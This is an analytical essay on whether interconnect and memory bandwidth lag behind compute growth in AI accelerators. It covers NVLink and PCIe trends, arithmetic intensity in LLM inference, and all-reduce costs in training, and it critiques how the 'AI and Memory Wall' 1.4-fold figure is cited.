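At 8 bits, computing speed grew at almost exactly the published rate of 3.0, much faster than NVLink bandwidth. At 16 bits, operations per byte of NVLink bandwidth rose only from 1,100 to about 1,300 in four years. Memory bandwidth grew faster than 16-bit computing speed, so operations per byte of memory traffic fell from 295 on the H100 to 208 on Rubin.

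The host link has also changed. In a Vera Rubin rack, each host processor connects to its two GPUs over NVLink-C2C, a version of NVLink that carries 1.8 terabytes per second in total. If the GPUs share it equally, each gets 900 GB/s, seven times what the H100 gets from PCIe. The 1.4 figure fit PCIe well, but PCIe is no longer the main link between processor and GPU in these machines.

Peak figures for links also leave out delay. *Purlin* (Aimuyo, Gandhi and Kozyrakis, 2026) measured the round trip over NVLink at 2.2 microseconds on the A100 and 2.8 on the B200, although bandwidth had tripled. To keep a link busy, a program must keep bandwidth × delay bytes in transit. The paper estimates that this amount rose from about 0.6 to 2.4 megabytes, which makes the bandwidth on the specification sheet harder to reach.

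### Lanes, chips and clusters

The bandwidth of a group of chips is a product:

total bandwidth = rate per lane × lanes per chip × number of chips.

The factors that determine interconnect bandwidth grow at different rates. The rate per lane depends on signalling technology. The number of lanes is a design decision, limited by pins, power and cost, and the number of chips depends mostly on how much a buyer will spend. Peak FLOP/s is also a product of several factors, which McCalpin gives for one processor package as clock frequency times operations per cycle per core times the number of cores. It therefore includes the gain from adding parallel units, which a per-lane rate leaves out.

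How much this matters depends on the link. Between the P100 and the B200, NVLink's rate per lane rose tenfold while the number of lanes went only from 32 to 36, so bandwidth per lane and per chip grew almost equally fast. In the chart's mixed series, the two reconstructed rates are further apart, at 1.43 and 1.58. With Rubin, NVIDIA doubled the maximum number of links per GPU from 18 to 36 but made no single link faster, even at the bandwidth first announced.

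NVLink joined at most eight GPUs in the V100, A100 and H100 generations, according to NVIDIA's table as copied by the server maker AMAX. With Blackwell, NVIDIA began selling racks in which 72 GPUs share one NVLink network, and Rubin keeps that number. (AMAX's table gives a maximum of 576 for Blackwell; NVIDIA's newer one lists 8 and 72.) Total NVLink bandwidth across the linked GPUs rose from 7.2 terabytes per second with eight H100s to 216 with 72 Rubins, a 30-fold increase in four years, or 5.5-fold every two years.

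That figure should not be compared with the 3.0 for a single chip, because nine times as many GPUs also do nine times as much arithmetic. The ratio of operations to bytes is the same for the rack as for one Rubin GPU. However, the fast link now reaches across the whole rack. Two H100s in different servers usually exchange data over a network port that carries about 50 GB/s each way. Two B200s in the same rack have 900 GB/s each way, even if they sit in different trays. Bandwidth between such a pair rose 18-fold in a single generation, and this increase appears in neither the growth rate of NVLink nor that of the network.

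The network switches that carry data beyond the rack have also improved faster than the estimated 1.4-fold every two years. Broadcom's Tomahawk switch chips went from 3.2 terabits per second in 2014 to 102.4 in 2025, about 1.9-fold every two years. Hashrate Index lists the same capacity for NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 switch, and 1.6 terabits per second of network bandwidth for each Rubin GPU. That bandwidth is four times that of the H100's port, which means it doubled every two years, the same rate as 16-bit computing speed. A switch's total capacity is a poor guide to the speed between two GPUs, though, because designers can use it for faster ports or for more of them.

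The total bandwidth of whole clusters and fleets grows faster still, because companies buy more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes leading systems with more than 100,000 AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped grows 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, which is at least 16-fold every two years, while the bandwidth of a single chip grows about 1.5-fold. Both figures are called growth in memory bandwidth, but the larger one mostly measures spending and can rise for years without any change in how long each chip waits for data.

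## Whether the growth gap shows a bottleneck, and how others cite it

Slow growth in bandwidth holds a program back only if moving the program's data takes longer than doing its arithmetic. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a framework for estimating the speed of machine-learning systems, writes the running time on one chip as

T = max(T_compute, T_memory).

T_compute is the number of operations divided by the speed of the arithmetic, and T_memory is the number of bytes divided by memory bandwidth. A chip can fetch data and calculate at once, so the larger term determines the time. Growth rates such as 3.0 and 1.6 describe only the hardware speeds in this calculation. The numbers of operations and bytes depend on the program, so the same chip can be short of bandwidth for one program and have plenty for another.

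### Arithmetic intensity

Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved, depends heavily on the shape of the matrices. Suppose a chip multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of 8-bit numbers. Each of the 16 entries in the product takes four multiplications and four additions, or 128 operations in all. Reading the two matrices and writing the result moves 48 bytes, so the intensity is 2.7 operations per byte. If the second matrix is a single column instead, there are 32 operations and 24 bytes, and the intensity is 1.3. The difference becomes enormous for matrices of realistic size:

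| Product, 8-bit numbers | Operations | Bytes moved | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 matrix by matrix | 128 | 48 | 2.7 |
| 4 × 4 matrix by vector | 32 | 24 | 1.3 |
| 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by matrix | 137 billion | 50 million | 2,731 |
| 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by vector | 34 million | 17 million | 2.0 |

These are upper limits because they assume that each number travels to or from memory only once. With 16-bit numbers, the values in the last column halve. The large matrix product then does about 1,370 operations per byte, far more than the 295 needed to keep an H100 busy, while the vector product does only one.

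Language models do both kinds of work. In the prefill stage, a model processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) together in matrix-matrix products. In the decode stage, it generates the answer one token at a time, mostly in matrix-vector products. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 16 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits. For a single user, an H100 takes about 4.8 milliseconds to read those weights from memory for each new token and 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so doubling its peak FLOP/s would not produce the token any sooner.

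A change in the ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth matters only for programs near the balance point. That point was 156 operations per byte on the A100, 295 on the H100 and 208 on Rubin, based on the specifications in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. A program that does 250 operations per byte would therefore be limited by arithmetic on the A100, by memory bandwidth on the H100, and by arithmetic again on Rubin.

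### The experiment on one processor

Gholami and colleagues tested this for memory in *AI and Memory Wall*. They ran three language models, BERT-Base, BERT-Large and GPT-2, on an Intel Gold 6242 server processor at several text lengths, with one input at a time (a batch size of 1). The BERT models process a whole text at once, using matrix-matrix products, while GPT-2 generates text token by token. For each model, they counted operations and bytes, assuming 8-bit values, and recorded the running time.

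GPT-2 was the slowest at every length, even though BERT-Large is a bigger model. The paper's text gives GPT-2 about the same operation count as BERT-Base, while a chart caption gives it a lower one. Either way, the amount of arithmetic cannot explain why GPT-2 was slower. Its memory traffic was orders of magnitude higher, which fits the explanation that the processor was waiting for data.

However, the experiment didn't vary memory bandwidth. Generating text token by token also repeats the fixed overhead of each step and leaves less work to do in parallel, which may have caused some of the delay. A cleaner test would change the bandwidth and keep the arithmetic the same. Comparing NVIDIA's H100 and H200 would do this, since the H200 has the same computing speed and 43% more memory bandwidth. If memory bandwidth alone limits a program, it should run up to 43% faster on the H200.

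Gholami and colleagues add two limits in a footnote. Summarising a long document may behave differently, because reading the document uses matrix-matrix multiplication. Serving many users in one batch may also behave differently, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for every user. At 16 bits, a batch of b users raises the arithmetic intensity of multiplying by the weights to roughly b operations per byte, so an H100 would need a batch of about 300 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

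Batching doesn't help with the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for the text so far, because each user has a separate cache. This part of decode stays short of bandwidth at any batch size, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. For Llama 3 8B, the cache for a 128,000-token text would take 17.2 gigabytes, more than the weights. Ding and Diep (2025) studied prefill in *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators*. In their analysis of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the intensity of prefill rose with prompt length only up to about 10,000 tokens and then fell.

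The memory-bottleneck claim is therefore well supported for decode when batches are small or texts are long. But the experiment used a single processor and measured no link between chips, so it is not evidence of an interconnect bottleneck.

### When communication holds up the arithmetic

The best early evidence on whether the growth gap leads to a bottleneck comes from *Tale of Two Cs*, a 2023 paper by Pati, Aga and colleagues at AMD and the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The paper compares computing and communication time in Transformer training under two ways of dividing the work. In data parallelism, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes different text, and the chips then add up their gradients, the corrections to the weights. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every layer, and the chips must add up their partial results before the next layer can start. Both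 methods do this addition with an operation called all-reduce, which gives every chip the total.

Pati and colleagues had four AMD MI210 GPUs. They profiled BERT training on one GPU, measured individual operations, and used the timings to project 196 larger setups, some with tensor parallelism across 256 chips. They estimated that these projections were off by less than 15%. In the setups they considered realistic, chips would spend 20 to 50% of training time waiting for communication. If computing speed grew twice as much as network bandwidth, that share would rise to 30 to 65%, and if it grew four times as much, to 40 to 75%.

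The time an all-reduce takes can be estimated with a formula from Kundu, Guo and colleagues, in *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training and Inference* (2024). For N chips in a ring,

T = 2K(N − 1)/(N × BW) + 2l(N − 1),

where K is the number of bytes to add up, BW is the bandwidth of the slowest link and l is the delay of each step. The first term depends on bandwidth and the second on latency.

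In this example, eight H100s train one feed-forward block, the part of a Transformer layer that holds most of its weights. The model is 8,192 numbers wide, and the block has two 8,192 × 32,768 matrices, which together take up 1.07 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The chips run at their peak of 990 trillion operations per second and send data at 450 GB/s over NVLink, or at 50 GB/s over a network between servers. Latency is negligible for transfers this large. The first three rows below show the backward pass, when the chips compute gradients, under data parallelism. The last row shows the forward pass under tensor parallelism.

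| Arrangement | Arithmetic (ms) | Communication (ms) | Waiting (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallel, 8,192 tokens per chip, NVLink | 17.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Data parallel, 1,024 tokens per chip, NVLink | 2.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Data parallel, 8,192 tokens per chip, network | 17.8 | 37.6 | 19.8 |
| Tensor parallel, 8,192 tokens in total, NVLink | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In data parallelism, chips can send one layer's gradients while they calculate the next layer's, so communication can overlap with arithmetic. In the first row, the overlap is complete, and links twice as fast would save no time. With fewer tokens, the arithmetic finishes before the communication does. The break-even point is about 1,900 tokens per chip over NVLink and 17,000 over the network, whatever the width of the model. If FLOP/s doubles relative to bandwidth, the break-even point doubles too, so the growth gap means developers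 need larger batches to keep communication fully overlapped.

In tensor parallelism, the next step needs the result of the all-reduce, so the chips wait for it even though communication takes less time than arithmetic. In the last row, they spend about a third of the time waiting. Doubling their FLOP/s would raise that share to nearly half and cut the total time by only a third. A wider model or fewer slices would reduce the share of time spent waiting, but more tokens would not, because they increase arithmetic and traffic by the same factor.

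In the most extreme scenario from Pati and colleagues, computing speed gains a factor of four on interconnect bandwidth. This would take 3.6 years at the growth rates in "AI and Memory Wall", or 4.3 years with the reconstructed per-device interconnect rate of 1.58 instead of 1.4. No such gain has occurred inside NVIDIA's servers, where 16-bit operations per byte of NVLink bandwidth rose by only about a fifth between the H100 and Rubin. The 40 to 75% figure is therefore a projection that depends on an assumption about hardware. Kundu and colleagues repeat it as what a "recent analysis suggests" will happen "as models and hardware evolve", without mentioning the fourfold condition.

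Kundu and colleagues' own modeling gives clearer evidence of a network bottleneck. They simulated training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs with successive generations of chips. Eventually, faster memory stopped helping because the network had become the constraint. Raising network bandwidth from 100 to 400 GB/s cut training time markedly.

Erdil (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, asked how large a training run can get before data movement seriously slows it. In his theoretical model, a three-month run starts to lose much of its hardware's capacity above about 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times the largest run at the time. Better links between servers would raise that threshold to about 10³⁰, and latency would make runs beyond about 10³¹ impossible. In this account the problem comes from the size of the run, so it would arise eventually even if bandwidth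 and computing speed grew at the same rate.

More recent work studies inference, the running of finished models. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) calculates the effect of using optical technology to make the links between chips four times as fast. The model would begin its answer sooner, because prefill, the processing of the prompt, involves heavy traffic between chips. But decode, the generation of the answer, could still limit the whole system, and users would then see less of the gain. The calculations assume ideal links with no extra delay.

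For decode, a link's latency may be more useful to measure than its bandwidth. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) argue that latency matters more because the chips exchange small messages very often. For one token in a model 8,192 numbers wide, for example, eight chips have to add up 16 kilobytes. In the all-reduce formula, the bandwidth term over NVLink is 0.06 microseconds, while the latency term is 14 microseconds if each step has a delay of one microsecond. Doubling the bandwidth would save only 0.03 microseconds, so the growth rate of bandwidth hardly matters in this case.

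### Who uses the figure, and for what

The 1.4-fold growth figure has become part of the argument for optical links. StorageReview's *SK hynix Takes Its Co-Packaged Optics Roadmap to Nature Electronics* describes a perspective article from August 2026 by the memory maker SK hynix and several universities. A chart in the article shows computing throughput growing 3-fold every two years, against 1.4-fold for interconnect bandwidth. The article uses these figures to argue for co-packaged optics, which converts electrical signals to optical ones right beside the processor. StorageReview gives no source for the figures, but they match those in "AI and Memory Wall".

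The figure is a poor fit for that purpose. StorageReview applies it to tens of thousands of processors spread over racks and pods, but the series behind it includes only PCIe and NVLink, and no network between racks. At that scale, the growth rate also depends heavily on what is measured. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), bisection bandwidth, the capacity between two halves of the machine, grew about 40-fold in eight years, which is 2.5-fold every two years. The number of chips also grew about 40-fold, so bisection bandwidth per chip barely changed, while each chip's 16-bit computing speed rose 50-fold. The two-year growth factor is therefore about 2.5 for the whole machine and 1.0 per chip, and neither is close to 1.4.

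SK hynix has a better argument for optics, which doesn't depend on the growth rate. TrendForce reports the company's point that copper links use more power and add more delay as speeds and distances increase. The company's target is more than 100 terabits per second per node at less than one picojoule per bit. At those limits, a node's links would draw 100 watts, compared with 500 watts at five picojoules per bit. A comparison of measured energy use would support optics much better than a 20-year trend.

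StorageReview also reports that stacked memory "effectively resolved" the bandwidth limits inside the package. This reverses the emphasis of "AI and Memory Wall". Citing only the paper's growth figures for computing speed (3.0) and interconnect bandwidth (1.4), without the 1.6 for memory, omits most of its argument.

Aigazine, a news site, repeats the 20-year totals of 60,000, 100 and 30 as if they were three measurements. It describes the 30 as growth in bandwidth "between chips", but the rate is probably too low under that reading.

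Other errors go back to the MEMCON conference in March 2024. For example, Data Science Central's account of the Microsoft manager's talk compares the bandwidth growth rates with a 750-fold growth in model size. Dividing 750 by 1.4, the growth in interconnect bandwidth, makes interconnect seem to fall behind 540-fold in two years, but the paper's own gap between computing speed and interconnect bandwidth is 2.1-fold. The account doesn't make clear whether the speaker or the reporter mixed up the figures.

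In the same article, Ramin Farjadrad, chief executive of the chip company Eliyan, says that over 20 years processing speed rose 30,000-fold, while DRAM and interconnect bandwidth each rose 30-fold. The article gives no source for these figures, which correspond to growth every two years of 2.8-fold for processing speed and 1.4-fold for both kinds of bandwidth. The interconnect figure matches the one in "AI and Memory Wall", but that paper gives 100-fold for DRAM bandwidth and 60,000-fold for computing speed. It would therefore be wrong to cite the paper for Farjadrad's set of figures.

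Some recent papers on the same problem use other numbers. Ma and Patterson do not cite "AI and Memory Wall" among their 20 references, but their magazine allows no more than 20, so the omission is not evidence that they reject the estimate. They write that the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 and memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, which is 2.4-fold and 1.8-fold every two years. They give no growth rate for interconnect bandwidth and have little need of one, because they emphasize latency.

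Del Sozzo and colleagues, who fitted their own trends, are more careful about what a gap implies, writing that memory bandwidth "may become a bottleneck" for computations that depend heavily on memory transfers. Seven reviewers of two earlier submissions by Prasanna accepted his core claim about the need for network capacity, but wanted him to prove it against software alternatives. Anyone who cites the 1.4 figure as a reason to buy or build faster links could reasonably be asked to do the same, since software that sends less data may solve the problem more cheaply.

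### Citing the figure

A sound citation gives the period, the hardware, the unit and the fact that the number is a fitted rate. Naming PCIe and NVLink prevents readers from applying the rate to networks or whole clusters. Since the paper leaves the unit open, a citation should admit this. A suitable wording would be:

Gholami and colleagues (2024) estimated that interconnect bandwidth grew about 1.4-fold every two years, by fitting a trend to six generations of PCIe and NVLink spanning roughly two decades. They do not say whether this is bandwidth per lane, per link or per device.

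A writer claiming that interconnect is the bottleneck needs a second source that reports what share of its running time a particular workload spends waiting for communication, and on what hardware.
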